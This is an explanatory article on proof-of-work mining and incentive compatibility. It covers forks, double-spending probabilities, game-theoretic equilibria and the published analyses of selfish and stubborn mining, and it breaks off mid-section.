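# Incentive-Compatible Mining in Proof-of-Work Networks

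## How a proof-of-work network records its history

A proof-of-work network is a set of computers that keep one shared record of payments with no bank, company or state in charge. Anyone may join without giving a name, and computing effort decides whose version of the record counts. Bitcoin, which started in January 2009, was the first of these networks and is the best known. The pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto set out its design in *Bitcoin*, a nine-page paper circulated in 2008.

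In digital money, a signature proves that a payment comes from the coin's owner, so nobody else can spend the coin. But the owner can still sign two payments of the same coin to two different people, and each will look valid on its own. Earlier schemes relied on a bank to check every coin against its books. Nakamoto replaced the bank with a public list of all payments, and then had to explain how strangers could agree on its contents.

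### From a payment to a block

Suppose a customer pays a merchant one bitcoin. Her software signs a message transferring the coin, then sends it to a few other computers on the network, known as nodes. Each node checks the message and forwards it to its neighbours. Soon most of the network has the message, but the payment is still pending.

A miner gathers pending payments into a block and adds the hash of the latest block in the record. A hash function turns any data into a number of fixed length, and nobody can predict that number without doing the calculation. Since every block contains the hash of the one before it, the blocks form a chain, and changing an old block would break every link after it.

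A valid block must have a hash below a certain target. The only known way to find one is to change a spare field in the block, the nonce, compute the hash, and try again. Checking the result takes one calculation. In March 2026, the mining pool AntPool (a pool is a group of miners who work together and share the proceeds) found a block whose hash begins with nineteen zeros in base 16. A single random try has about one chance in 7.6 × 10²² of producing at least that many leading zeros.

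Each try is like a lottery ticket, so a miner who controls a fraction α of the network's total computing power, called her hash power share, has probability α of finding the next block first. *SoK* (Bonneau, Miller and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, points out that if the puzzle took a fixed amount of work instead, the most powerful miner could expect to find every block first. Because the tries are random, someone who has searched for an hour is also no closer to finding a block than someone who has just begun, so a miner can drop one block and start on another without losing any progress.

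The winner broadcasts her block. The nodes check every payment in it and reject the block if any is invalid. Otherwise, the miners start work on the next block, which will include the hash of the winner's block. The merchant's payment now has one confirmation, and it gains another with each block that miners add on top.

Blocks arrive at random, once every ten minutes on average. The software maintains that average by adjusting the difficulty of the puzzle. After every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the nodes use the blocks' timestamps to calculate how fast they arrived. The nodes lower the target if the blocks came too fast, which makes the puzzle harder, and raise it if they came too slowly. The pace drifts between adjustments, so *Strategies for quantum-enabled Bitcoin miners* lets the arrival rate vary with the ratio of hash power to difficulty.

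Because of the difficulty adjustment, if every miner doubles her equipment, the network soon produces blocks no faster than before. Over the long run, miners divide a fixed flow of blocks, so one miner can gain a larger share only if others receive less.

### Forks and the longest chain

A new block takes about two seconds to reach 90% of the Bitcoin network, according to Barucca, Campajola and Xu (2024) in *How the interplay between power concentration, competition, and propagation affects the resource efficiency...*. If a second miner finds a block in that time, the chain forks into two rival tips, even though nobody has misbehaved.

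Miners resolve a fork by the longest-chain rule. They extend the longest branch they know of, and if two are equally long, they usually extend the one that reached them first. Eventually someone finds a block that makes one branch longer, and everyone moves to it. The blocks on the losing branch are then stale. They were valid, but their finders receive no reward (*Strategies for quantum-enabled Bitcoin miners*, 2026). Most of the payments in them are usually also in the winning branch.

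Strictly speaking, the "longest" branch is the one with the most accumulated work. Bonneau and colleagues explain that if the network simply counted blocks, an attacker could put false timestamps on a private branch to lower its difficulty, then add many blocks with little work.

Maeda, Sakurai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Incentive Compatibility of Block Propagation in Bitcoin*, model the chance of a fork as 1 − exp(−d/T), where d is the delay between two miners and T is the average time between blocks. A delay of two seconds and a block interval of 600 seconds give about 0.3%. Decker and Wattenhofer, in *Information Propagation in the Bitcoin Network* (2013), tested whether delay was the main cause of forks. Their model predicted a fork rate of 1.78%, and they measured 1.69%. Maeda and colleagues cite a much lower reference rate for Bitcoin, 0.015%. The true rate may well be higher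 than the observed rate, because nodes do not normally forward a block that arrives second in a tie, and many losing blocks leave little trace.

A fork on 23 March 2026 shows the whole process and how hard it can be to interpret. *Two block reorg at height 941880* (b10c, 2026) collects the records. AntPool published a block, and another pool, ViaBTC, extended it two minutes later. Meanwhile, Foundry, a pool with roughly a third of the hash power, had found two blocks at the same heights. Foundry then found a third, which made its branch the longest, so the network switched to it and the other two pools' blocks went stale. This replacement of recent blocks by a longer branch is called a reorganisation.

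Very few nodes had seen Foundry's first two blocks before the third appeared, and one participant in the discussion suspected selfish mining, the deliberate withholding of blocks to waste rivals' work. b10c disagreed and ran a test with Bitcoin's standard software in which one miner merely preferred its own block in each tie. The same pattern appeared, with the late blocks reaching only the miner's immediate neighbours. The records can therefore be explained without withholding, although the test does not rule it out.

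Delay also gives large miners a slight edge, because a miner's own blocks don't compete with each other. *Propagation Delay and Mining Centralization* reports a simulation with a five-second delay in which a miner with 30% of the hash power lost 0.51% of her blocks, while a miner with 1% lost about 1%. The larger miner ended up with 30.05% of all blocks in the chain. So a miner's share of blocks is very close to her share of hash power, but not exactly equal to it.

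### Double-spending, and why waiting helps

A dishonest customer can try to cause a reorganisation on purpose in order to double-spend a coin. *Analysis of hashrate-based double-spending* (Rosenfeld, 2012) describes the steps. The attacker pays the merchant in public and secretly starts a branch from the block before that payment, including a conflicting payment of the same coin to himself. He waits until the merchant has seen enough confirmations and has handed over the goods. If his secret branch is or becomes longer than the public one, he publishes it, and the merchant loses both the goods and the payment. The attacker can double-spend only his own coins, because honest nodes would reject a block that created coins from nothing or took someone else's.

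Waiting helps because the attacker usually has to win a race from behind. Let α be his hash power share and z the number of blocks by which he trails. The next block is his with probability α, which narrows the gap by one; otherwise the gap widens by one. Write r for the chance that he ever makes up a single block. Either he finds the next block, or he falls one further behind and has two to make up, so

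r = α + (1 − α)r².

For α below one half, the solution that applies is r = α/(1 − α). To make up z blocks he must do this z times over, which gives the catch-up formula in Nakamoto's paper:

probability of catching up = (α/(1 − α))^z.

An attacker with 30% of the hash power who is six blocks behind has a (3/7)⁶, or about 0.6%, chance of ever catching up. Each additional block the attacker is behind cuts that chance by more than half. An attacker with at least half of the hash power is certain to catch up eventually from any distance, so a majority attack is a separate problem.

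A merchant who waits for six confirmations faces a risk of 15.6%, not 0.6%, from an attacker with 30% of the hash rate. The formula that gives 0.6% assumes the attacker is already six blocks behind, but a real attacker mines while the merchant waits. In the time honest miners take to find six blocks, he finds 2.6 on average, and he finds none in only 12% of attempts. Rosenfeld calculates the 15.6% by weighting each possible amount of progress by its probability. (He gives the attacker one block mined in advance but requires him to overtake the honest chain, not just draw level, and the two assumptions cancel out.) In half of the successful attempts, the attacker finds at least six blocks before the sixth confirmation arrives, so he has nothing left to make up.

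Six confirmations bring the risk down to 0.06% against an attacker with 10% of the hash power. Six is the customary number, but Rosenfeld calls it arbitrary, as do Bonneau and colleagues. By Nakamoto's slightly different calculation, a merchant who wants a risk below 0.1% needs 5 blocks on top of the one with her payment if the attacker has 10% of the hash power, 24 if he has 30%, and 340 (more than two days' worth) if he has 45%.

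### What miners earn and what they spend

Miners supply the honest hash power that the attacker has to outpace, and they do it for money. Each block may pay its finder a subsidy of newly issued coins. The subsidy began at 50 bitcoins and halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years, until it runs out around 2140. The finder also collects the fees that users attach to their payments. By late 2025 the subsidy was 3.125 bitcoins, and *Propagation Delay and Mining Centralization* gives an average total reward of 3.16, so fees made up about 1% of the reward.

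Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013), in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries*, work out how much mining such a reward will attract. Let the network produce R blocks per second, each worth V dollars, and let all miners together spend C dollars per second. If everyone buys hash power at the same price, a miner who accounts for a hundredth of the spending earns a hundredth of the rewards. Mining is then profitable as long as C is less than RV. Newcomers keep arriving until

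C = RV,

that is, until total spending on mining equals total rewards. This is the free-entry condition. At 3.16 bitcoins a block and the price of $110,000 that the same 2025 analysis assumes, rewards come to about $50 million a day, and spending should tend towards that sum.

It is only a tendency, because the derivation assumes that miners can enter and leave instantly, while in practice they have already paid for their machines. Kroll and colleagues note that such miners have reason to keep mining as long as the rewards cover their running costs, even if they never recover the cost of the equipment.

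### Mining as a game

No authority makes miners follow these rules, and Kroll and colleagues observe that people will follow them only as far as they have an incentive to. Game theory is the study of such situations. A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs that depend on what everyone chooses. An equilibrium is a choice of one strategy for each player such that no player can gain by changing only her own.

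Suppose two miners each have half of the hash power and face a fork with two equally long branches. Neither miner found any of the blocks on them. Each must pick a branch and stay on it. A new block is worth 1 if its branch survives and 0 otherwise. If both miners pick the same branch, that branch survives, and each has an even chance of finding the next block, so each has an expected payoff of ½. If they pick different branches, and we assume that each branch is equally likely to survive, each miner's expected payoff drops to ¼.

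| | Second miner extends left | Second miner extends right |
|---|---|---|
| **First miner extends left** | ½ each | ¼ each |
| **First miner extends right** | ¼ each | ½ each |

Each miner does best on the same branch as the other, so both mining on the left is an equilibrium, and so is both mining on the right. Kroll and colleagues prove something similar for any number of miners. If all the others follow a rule under which they keep building on the block they last added, a miner who builds elsewhere finds blocks no faster and risks finding them on a branch that nobody else will extend. The longest-chain rule is one of infinitely many such rules. Kroll and colleagues suggest that miners settled on it because the original software used it, and that newcomers follow the majority.

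The answer changes if one of the branches ends in a miner's own block. b10c gives the example of a pool with 1% of the hash power that has just found a block, while the other 99% are working on a rival's. If the pool joins them, it has a 1% chance of finding the next block and earning one reward. If it stays on its own block, it has the same chance of finding the next one but would earn two rewards, because its earlier block would also count. The pool therefore does better by staying. The longest-chain rule allows this because the branches are equally long, but if the pool heard of the rival's block first, it has a financial incentive to depart from the usual way of breaking ties.

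This is a minor liberty, and there may be larger ones. The miners in Kroll and colleagues' model choose only where to mine, and everyone sees each block as soon as it exists. Real miners can also choose when to publish their blocks. Nakamoto considered a greedy attacker with more computing power than all the honest miners together, and argued that he "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules". Doing so would bring him more new coins than everyone else combined, whereas undermining the system would also undermine his own wealth. But the paper never works out the payoffs behind this expectation, which concerns one very large attacker. It leaves open why a miner of any size who could profit by breaking the rules would keep following them.

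## What it means for a mining protocol to be incentive compatible

Nakamoto came closest to working out those payoffs in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, a reply on a cryptography mailing list. A critic had pointed out that criminals routinely control "zombie farms", networks of 100,000 or more hijacked computers, and could overwhelm honest users. Nakamoto answered that most farms would be too small to do so, and that their owners could still make money by mining. Their mining would add to the computing power a larger farm had to beat, leaving more farms too small to attack. Only the very largest might succeed, and Nakamoto doubted that its owner could earn as much by double-spending as by mining. In this account the smaller farms are the honest nodes, whatever else their owners do, though Nakamoto added "I need a better term than 'honest'".

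Nakamoto's argument assumes that an attacker can double-spend only his own coins, which is true, and that repeated fraud brings in less than mining, which is a guess about amounts. It also assumes that an attacker would not want to undermine the value of his own wealth, but losing that wealth would not deter a saboteur who gains from the network's collapse. Finally, it implicitly assumes that a powerful miner can only defraud merchants or follow the rules. A miner could also leave every payment alone and break the rules only to win a larger share of the blocks. To find out whether this is profitable, we have to write down everything a miner can do and what each action earns.

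### A formal definition

Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz (2026), in *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining*, set out a game that computer scientists widely use for this purpose. The players are a fixed set of miners. Miner i has hash power share αᵢ, and the shares add up to 1. Time runs in periods, and each period has three steps:

1. Every miner picks an existing block to build on. It can be the tip of the longest public chain, an older block, or a block that only she knows about.
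2. Chance selects one miner to find a block, with probability αᵢ for miner i.
3. Every miner decides which of her unpublished blocks, if any, to make public.

A miner sees all public blocks and all her own, but not the blocks that others are withholding. Her strategy specifies which block she will mine on and which of her blocks she will publish, for everything she might observe.

Her payoff is her long-run share of the final chain:

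uᵢ = (miner i's blocks in the longest public chain) ÷ (all blocks in that chain), as time goes to infinity.

(Under some odd strategies this fraction never settles down, so Mueller-Frank and colleagues use the lowest level to which it keeps returning. If several chains tie for longest, they take the average.) When everyone mines honestly, every block enters a single chain, and the law of large numbers makes each miner's payoff equal to her share of the power. Honest mining is therefore an equilibrium if, for every miner i and every other strategy s she might adopt,

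expected payoff from s, while the others mine honestly ≤ αᵢ.

A single strategy that earns a miner more than following the protocol is enough to show that the protocol is not incentive compatible. Proving that a protocol is incentive compatible is much harder, because the proof has to cover every possible strategy, including those with several private branches.

So far the definition concerns one particular set of miners. Sakurai, Nakai and Shudo (2026), in *Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining*, extend it to the protocol as a whole. They call a protocol incentive compatible at a limit c if honest mining is an equilibrium in every network where no miner's share exceeds c. The incentive-compatibility threshold is the least upper bound of these limits:

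α* = sup {c : the protocol is incentive compatible at c}.

The protocol is then incentive compatible at every limit below α* and at none above it. At α* itself it can go either way.

Suppose that the threshold α* is 0.25. Five miners with 20% each have no reason to deviate from the protocol. If two of them merge, the new miner has 40% and can gain by deviating. In Sakurai and colleagues' model, every miner above the threshold can gain by deviating, because a large miner can copy whatever works for a smaller one by using part of her equipment to deviate and mining honestly with the rest.

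The value of α* depends on what the other miners do in a tie and on which moves the model allows. Sakurai and colleagues cite *Blockchain Mining Games* by Kiayias and colleagues (2016), which placed the threshold between 0.308 and 0.455. That paper allowed only a narrow set of moves and assumed that honest miners never extend the deviator's branch in a tie.

The threshold also depends on the payoff. *Optimal Reward Allocation via Proportional Splitting* (Aumayr, Avarikioti et al., 2025) lists the payoffs that researchers have used: the coins a miner earns or her share of all rewards, each with or without her costs subtracted, and versions that include penalties or outside income such as bribes. A protocol can be incentive compatible under one payoff and not another, so a claim of incentive compatibility means little unless it specifies the payoff. Some proofs establish only an ε-equilibrium,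 in which a miner can gain at most a small amount ε by deviating.

### Fault tolerance, truthfulness and coalitions

People easily confuse incentive compatibility with Byzantine fault tolerance, a concept from computer science. A system is Byzantine fault tolerant if it keeps working when a certain fraction of its participants are Byzantine, meaning that they may behave in any way. The concept assumes that the rest follow the rules, even if they would earn more by breaking them. Nakamoto's catch-up formula makes the same assumption, since it gives an attacker's chance of catching up with miners who always follow the rules. The familiar threshold of one half also depends on this assumption.

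A protocol can be fault tolerant and still fail to be incentive compatible. A miner with 40% of the power is unlikely to reverse a payment buried under a hundred blocks, but she may still collect more than 40% of the blocks by breaking the rules. If she can, other miners have a reason to copy her, and the honest majority that fault tolerance requires may shrink. Incentive compatibility, however, does not protect against someone willing to lose money to do damage.

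The term "incentive compatible" can also cause confusion because in economics it often describes a procedure in which people do best by telling the truth. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to her. Mining is different because the software cannot check what really happened.

Suppose a customer signs two conflicting payments and a miner receives them in the order they were signed. Nakamoto wrote that the earlier payment counts, but messages reach nodes in different orders, so his design has the nodes agree on which came first. If everyone else builds on a block containing the later payment, the miner earns nothing by insisting on the earlier one, even though she is right about the order. Nodes also cannot reliably tell a new block from one its finder withheld for ten minutes, because the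 finder writes the timestamp. The rules can at most make prompt publication on the agreed branch pay better than any alternative. The agreed history will usually be the true one, but incentive compatibility does not guarantee it.

The definition also covers only one deviator at a time, so it does not rule out profitable coalitions. If the threshold is 0.25, none of the five miners with 20% each can gain alone, but two who pool their blocks and split the proceeds act as one miner with 40%. To be safe, we have to compare α* with the combined share of any group that might cooperate. Nakamoto's paper does require the honest nodes to outweigh any cooperating group of attackers, but his argument about motives considers the farms one at a time. Aumayr and colleagues cite FruitChains, a redesigned blockchain with an explicit guarantee that no coalition below a stated share of the power can gain more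 than a margin of ε over its fair share.

### Good and bad equilibria

Even if honest mining is an equilibrium, it need not be the only one. Kroll and colleagues' proof works for the longest-chain rule and for infinitely many others. For instance, miners could stay with whichever branch began first at every fork, however long the other one grew. In their model, a miner could not gain by following the longest chain if everyone else followed this rule. The rule would do little harm, since miners who all obeyed it would still produce a single chain. Other equilibria are worse for the miners.

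Biais, Bisière and colleagues (2019), in *The Blockchain Folk Theorem*, look for such equilibria. The title refers to a common belief that a single chain will prevail as long as messages travel instantly and nobody double-spends. Miners in their model see each block as soon as it is mined and choose only which block to extend. They cannot sell their coins immediately (in Bitcoin they must wait 100 blocks). When a miner does sell, at a random time, the price depends on how many miners are then working on the chain that contains her block, and her coins are worthless if there is only one or none.

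Each miner therefore has reason to mine on the same branch as the others. In one equilibrium they all follow the longest-chain rule, a single chain grows, and every miner earns as much as she can, which supports the common belief. But suppose the miners all expect that, at some public signal, everyone will go back six blocks and start a new branch from there. The signal, which economists call a sunspot, need not be related to mining. When it appears, a miner who stays on the old branch can expect nobody to extend her blocks, so she switches too. The last six blocks go stale, and the miners who found them lose the rewards. Nobody earns more as a result, but no miner could have done better by staying on the old branch alone.

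A fork can also last. Biais and colleagues show that, with at least four miners, a majority may leave for a new branch while a minority stays on the old one for good. A miner who leaves can expect her future blocks to be worth more, because more miners are working on the new branch. But her departure lowers the value of the unsold coins she earned on the old branch, which Biais and colleagues call her vested interest. Miners with few such coins leave while those with many stay, and the new coins each group earns give it more reason to remain on its branch.

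Bitcoin had a coordination problem of this kind on 11 March 2013, when miners who ran version 0.7 of the software rejected a block that version 0.8 accepted. The 0.8 branch was longer and had most of the hash power, so the usual rule favoured it. Developers and miners discussed it online, and one large pool, BTC Guild, offered to tip the balance towards 0.7 if the others agreed. After it switched, the 0.7 branch overtook the 0.8 branch. The episode took about eight hours. More than 24 blocks went stale, including some of BTC Guild's own, and at one point the price of a bitcoin fell from about $48 to $36. BTC Guild may have acted for the common good, but switching also made sense as self-interest if its operator believed the 0.7 branch would win anyway.

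The episode shows that expectations can outweigh the longest-chain rule, but it began with a software fault, not an arbitrary signal. Long forks are rare in Biais and colleagues' data. Of the 935 forks reported between March 2014 and December 2017, 928 were a single block long. The good equilibrium in their model also does not make Bitcoin incentive compatible in the sense defined above, because the model's miners cannot withhold blocks and, with constant difficulty, none of them gains when a rival's block goes stale.

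### When the largest miner owns the whole chain

Miners in Mueller-Frank and colleagues' game can withhold blocks, and the game has a wide range of equilibria. If one miner has a larger share than each of the others, even if it is less than a majority, there is always an equilibrium in which she ends up with practically the entire chain.

Suppose miners A, B and C have 40%, 35% and 25% of the hash power, and each builds only on her own blocks and publishes them immediately. Three separate chains then grow. After 1,000 blocks in total, A's chain has about 400, B's about 350 and C's about 250. B still has about a 3% chance of being ahead of A at this point, but after 10,000 blocks A leads by about 500 and B has almost no chance. In the long run, the longest chain is A's, and it contains only her blocks.

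No miner can gain by changing her strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. A already has the maximum payoff. If B adds a block to the end of A's chain, A ignores it and keeps building from her own last block. B can extend this side branch by herself, but she falls behind because she has 35% of the power against A's 40%. If B builds on C's blocks, C ignores her as well. C is in the same position as B, with even less power. B and C could break the equilibrium together by extending each other's blocks, since their joint chain would grow with 60% of the power and outpace A's.

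| Long-run share of the longest chain | A (40%) | B (35%) | C (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mine honestly | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Each builds only on her own blocks | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B and C extend each other's blocks, A builds alone | 0% | 58% | 42% |

Mueller-Frank and colleagues do not consider this equilibrium realistic. In practice, B and C would have no reason to go on mining, and Bitcoin would probably lose its value. Their model leaves out electricity costs and doesn't let miners quit, so B and C keep mining for no reward. The result still matters because it shows that miners may not end up at the honest equilibrium even when one is proven to exist.

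Once a miner has more than half of the hash power, the good equilibrium no longer exists. Whatever the other miners do, she can build on her own blocks and ignore theirs, and her chain will eventually outgrow every other. She would switch to this strategy if she were getting any less than the whole chain, so in every equilibrium her payoff is 1 and the others get nothing. α* therefore cannot be above one half in this game, whatever rule miners use to choose between branches. Below one half the protocol can be improved, and Mueller-Frank and colleagues prove that a modified rule, inertial mining, makes the fair outcome an equilibrium.

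This result undermines part of Nakamoto's argument. His greedy attacker chooses between stealing back payments and mining by the rules, which would earn him, say, 60% of the new coins. But he can also ignore everyone else's blocks and take all of the new coins without reversing any of his own payments. Nakamoto could reply that the coins would lose their value once people noticed. That may well be true, but then the threat of a falling price restrains the attacker, and the payoff in this game doesn't include the price.

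### When rewards can replace the honest majority

Badertscher, Garay and colleagues (2018), in *But Why Does It Work?*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about large miners. Cryptographers had proved Bitcoin secure if most of the hash power is honest, while game theorists had mostly predicted attacks. Badertscher and colleagues were puzzled because the largest pools could have combined into a majority, yet they knew of no fork or serious slowdown that anyone had traced to a profit-seeking attack.

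Their method, rational protocol design, is a game with two moves. A designer first chooses a protocol for the honest miners. An attacker, who knows what the designer has chosen, then decides how to attack it. He may control any number of miners and can recruit more along the way, so the analysis covers whole coalitions and not just one deviator. Unlike the Byzantine attacker, he is interested only in money:

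attacker's payoff = (coins from his blocks in the final chain) × (dollars per coin) − (his mining costs).

The designer has a similar payoff on behalf of the honest miners, but also cares about the health of the chain. Badertscher and colleagues call a protocol incentive compatible if both sides do best by running it as written. Sakurai and colleagues use a different definition and a different payoff.

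In a simple case where every block pays the same fixed reward, no coalition gains by deviating, however large it is. As in Kroll and colleagues' proof, deviating does not help a coalition find blocks faster, and forking or withholding can only put some of its blocks at risk.

This is consistent with the result that a majority miner takes everything, because the two analyses define the payoff differently. This one counts a miner's coins, while the other measures her share of the blocks in the chain. Suppose miners find 1,000 blocks, and one miner with 60% of the power finds 600 of them. If she is honest, the chain has 1,000 blocks and 600 are hers. If she ignores the other miners' blocks, the chain has only 600 blocks and all of them are hers. Her share rises from 60% to 100%, but she earns the same number of coins.

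The favourable result holds only under certain conditions:

- The attacker's income comes from block rewards and fees alone. He takes no bribes and does not profit from a fall in the price.
- Mining is profitable on average. Otherwise the honest miners do better to stop, and Badertscher and colleagues prove that the protocol is then no longer incentive compatible.
- The difficulty of the puzzle is fixed. Bitcoin's is not, and the paper leaves that case to future research.
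- Enough payments with the highest permitted fee are waiting for every block to reach the maximum reward.
- Miners and users are different people, so a miner cares about the fee on a payment but not about who receives the money.

The condition on fees is needed because a few fees much higher than the rest can make an attack profitable. An attacker with, say, two thirds of the mining power can keep two branches alive, include the same high-fee transactions in both, and collect the rewards on each. Badertscher and colleagues prove that the protocol does not withstand this attack for arbitrary fees, so it has to rely on an honest majority. Even with an honest majority, a miner has some reason to keep high-fee transactions to herself instead of passing them on. As a remedy, the paper suggests fixing the total fees that a block may collect. As long as enough transactions are waiting, miners could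 always fill a block to that total, so every block would be worth the same.

The separation of miners from users affects Nakamoto's argument most. He compared the profits of mining with those of buying goods and then taking the money back, and a miner who does the latter is also a user. Badertscher and colleagues leave out double-spending, so they can explain why a majority motivated by rewards and fees would not disrupt the chain, but not why it would not double-spend against merchants. Three years later, Badertscher, Lu and Zikas (2021) addressed majority attacks in *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks*, which opens with the example of a customer who sells 100 coins to an exchange for $5,000.

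## Selfish mining and the share of power at which it pays

Before 2013, most people who wrote about Bitcoin assumed that a miner with less than half of the hash power could not raise her share of the blocks by breaking the rules. *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) showed that she can. In the paper's strategy, selfish mining, she withholds new blocks and releases them when doing so makes other miners' blocks worthless. She finds blocks no faster and loses some of her own, but the other miners may lose more.

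In *Majority Is Not Enough*, the later journal version, Eyal and Sirer mention a forerunner of selfish mining, a "mining cartel attack" that users of a Bitcoin forum had discussed. The cartel would have published two blocks for every block the honest miners published, which is less effective than selfish mining. The discussion offered no analysis beyond a brief note on a simulation.

### The strategy, state by state

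Suppose one selfish miner, or a pool that acts as a single miner, has a share α of the hash power and everyone else is honest. Suppose also that blocks spread through the network in negligible time. The selfish miner's actions depend only on her lead, the number of blocks by which her private branch is longer than the public one.

When the selfish miner has no lead, she works on the tip of the public chain like everyone else. If an honest miner finds the next block, she accepts it and nobody loses anything. If she finds it, she keeps it secret and starts on the block after it.

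The selfish miner now has a lead of one block, while the honest miners are still looking for a block at the same height. If she finds a second block before they find their first, her lead grows to two. If they find theirs first, she publishes her block at once, and the network has two public branches of equal length.

In this tie, she mines on her own block. Some of the honest miners do too, because her block reached them first. The tie share γ is the fraction of honest power that works on her branch. The tie can end in three ways:

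- With probability α, she finds the next block and publishes it. Both of her blocks count, and the honest block goes stale.
- With probability γ(1 − α), an honest miner extends her block. She keeps one block, the finder earns one, and the rival honest block goes stale.
- With probability (1 − γ)(1 − α), an honest miner extends the honest block. The honest miners keep two blocks, and hers goes stale.

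When a selfish miner has a private lead of two blocks and the honest miners find one, she publishes both of hers, and everyone moves to her branch because it is one block longer. Her two blocks stay in the chain and the honest block goes stale.

When her lead is three or more blocks, she publishes one block each time the honest miners find one. She still has at least two unpublished blocks, so the honest block will eventually go stale, whichever branch its finder was extending. Since she has less than half of the power, her lead eventually shrinks to two. When the honest miners then find another block, she publishes everything and starts again.

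A selfish miner risks losing only one block at a time, the first one she hides. Once she finds a second, she cannot lose either.

### From the states to a share of the chain

Eyal and Sirer calculate how often the system is in each state and add up the blocks each side earns in that state. We can reach the same result by counting blocks per attempt, where an attempt begins each time the selfish miner hides a first block.

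Before each attempt, the honest miners find (1 − α)/α blocks on average, all of which count. Once an attempt begins, they find the next block with probability 1 − α, which leads to a tie. Given the three outcomes above, a tie yields an average of 2α + γ(1 − α) blocks for the attacker and (2 − γ)(1 − α) for the others.

With probability α she finds the next block herself and has a lead of two. From then on, her lead shrinks by 1 − 2α per block on average, so it takes 1/(1 − 2α) blocks to fall from two to one. The honest miners find a fraction 1 − α of these, and all of their blocks go stale. She ends up with one block more than they found, or (2 − 3α)/(1 − 2α) on average. Per attempt, this gives

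her blocks = (1 − α)(2α + γ(1 − α)) + α(2 − 3α)/(1 − 2α),

others' blocks = (1 − α)/α + (1 − α)²(2 − γ).

Her share R of the chain is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two, which simplifies to Eyal and Sirer's formula:

R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)].

They checked it against a simulation of 1,000 equal miners, some of whom formed a selfish pool, and the results matched.

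A selfish miner with 30% of the power who loses every tie (γ = 0) earns 1.245 blocks per attempt while the others earn 3.313. Her share is 1.245/4.558, or 27.3%, which is less than the 30% she would get by mining honestly. A miner with 35%, also losing every tie, earns 1.563 blocks to the others' 2.702, which gives her 36.7%. The next table shows what happens to every 1,000 blocks the miners find.

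| Her hash power | Tie share γ | Her stale blocks | Others' stale blocks | Blocks in the chain | Her share of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 85 | 127 | 788 | 27.3% |
| 30% | ½ | 42 | 169 | 788 | 32.7% |
| 30% | 1 | 0 | 212 | 788 | 38.1% |
| 35% | 0 | 74 | 174 | 752 | 36.7% |

Selfish mining pays if a selfish miner's share of the stale blocks is smaller than her share of the mining power. It doesn't pay in the first row, where she has 30% of the power and 40% of the stale blocks, but it does in the last row, where she has 35% of the power and 30% of the stale blocks. The tie share affects whose blocks go stale but not how many.

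In the last row, she also ends up with 276 blocks, instead of the 350 that honest mining would have given her. Her share is larger even though she has fewer blocks, so whether she makes more money depends on how the difficulty adjusts.

To find the threshold, we set R > α. After we cancel a common factor of (1 − α)², the condition becomes 3α + γ(1 − 2α) > 1, or

α > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ).

The share of mining power above which selfish mining is profitable depends on γ, the fraction of honest power that mines on the selfish miner's block in a tie. This threshold is one third if γ = 0, one quarter if γ = 1/2, and zero if γ = 1. When γ = 1, a miner of any size gains because even her first hidden block is safe: if a competing block appears, she publishes hers and all honest miners build on it.

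### How large the tie share might be

Eyal and Sirer argue that a selfish miner can bring γ close to 1, and the threshold close to zero, by adding enough nodes that do no mining to the network. She publishes her block only after she hears of the rival one, so the rival block has a head start, which would otherwise tend to keep γ small. As soon as one of her nodes receives word of a rival block, it relays her block instead.

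Nayak, Kumar and colleagues consider values of γ from 0 to 0.92 plausible in *Stubborn Mining*. An attacker can raise γ by taking up the limited connections each node accepts and by skipping two optional steps in the exchange nodes use to pass on a block. But some well-connected nodes run customised software that speeds up honest blocks, and large miners are believed to have direct links to each other. An attacker gains less from flooding the public network as more hash power is connected through those links.

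These are arguments about what an attacker could achieve, not measurements of γ during an attack. The figure of one third doesn't depend on them, because Eyal and Sirer's strategy increases the share of the rewards going to any miner with more than a third of the power, however badly connected she is. For smaller miners, whether the strategy does so depends on γ, which is why Eyal and Sirer proposed changing how miners break ties.

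### Stubborn mining

Eyal and Sirer's strategy is cautious in two ways. The selfish miner publishes everything as soon as her lead is in danger, and she gives up as soon as the public chain is ahead. Nayak and colleagues tested what happens if she takes more risks. They describe three kinds of stubbornness, which she can combine:

- A lead-stubborn miner doesn't cash in when her lead falls from two to one. She publishes just enough to produce a tie and keeps her last block hidden.
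- An equal-fork-stubborn miner who finds a block during a tie keeps it secret, although publishing it would win the tie.
- A trail-stubborn miner goes on working on her branch when it has fallen behind, up to a set number of blocks.

Each gamble may cost her blocks that she could have secured. In return, the honest miners may waste more work before they find out that their branch has lost. *Bitcoin Selfish Mining and Dyck Words* derives exact formulas for the first two kinds, and with γ = ½ the formulas in *Bitcoin Selfish Mining and Dyck Words* (2019) give these shares:

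| Strategy, with γ = ½ | Miner with 30% of the power | Miner with 40% of the power |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mining | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Selfish mining | 32.7% | 52.6% |
| Lead-stubborn mining | 32.0% | 54.7% |
| Equal-fork-stubborn mining | 31.1% | 56.6% |

The smaller miner does best with plain selfish mining, while the larger one does best with a riskier strategy. Nayak and colleagues likewise found that no single strategy is best in all cases. Stubborn mining earned up to 25% more than selfish mining, and trail-stubbornness alone earned up to 13% more.

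They also combined withholding with an eclipse attack, in which the attacker controls all of a victim's connections and so decides which blocks the victim sees. For most of the values they tried, the attacker did better by sharing her private branch with the victim than by wasting the victim's work. The victim could then earn more than without the attack, and so had little reason to resist it.

### Computing the best strategy

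Testing strategies one at a time cannot show that any of them is optimal. Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, compute the attacker's best strategy against honest miners. They model the attack as a kind of Markov decision process, in which the odds of what happens next depend only on the current state and the action chosen.

A state records how many blocks the attacker has found since the branches split, how many the honest miners have found, and whether a tie is possible or already under way. In each state she has up to four actions. She can adopt the public branch and lose her own, override it by publishing a longer one, match it by publishing one of equal length, or wait. Sapirshtein and colleagues argue that no other action, such as returning to a branch she has abandoned, could earn her more.

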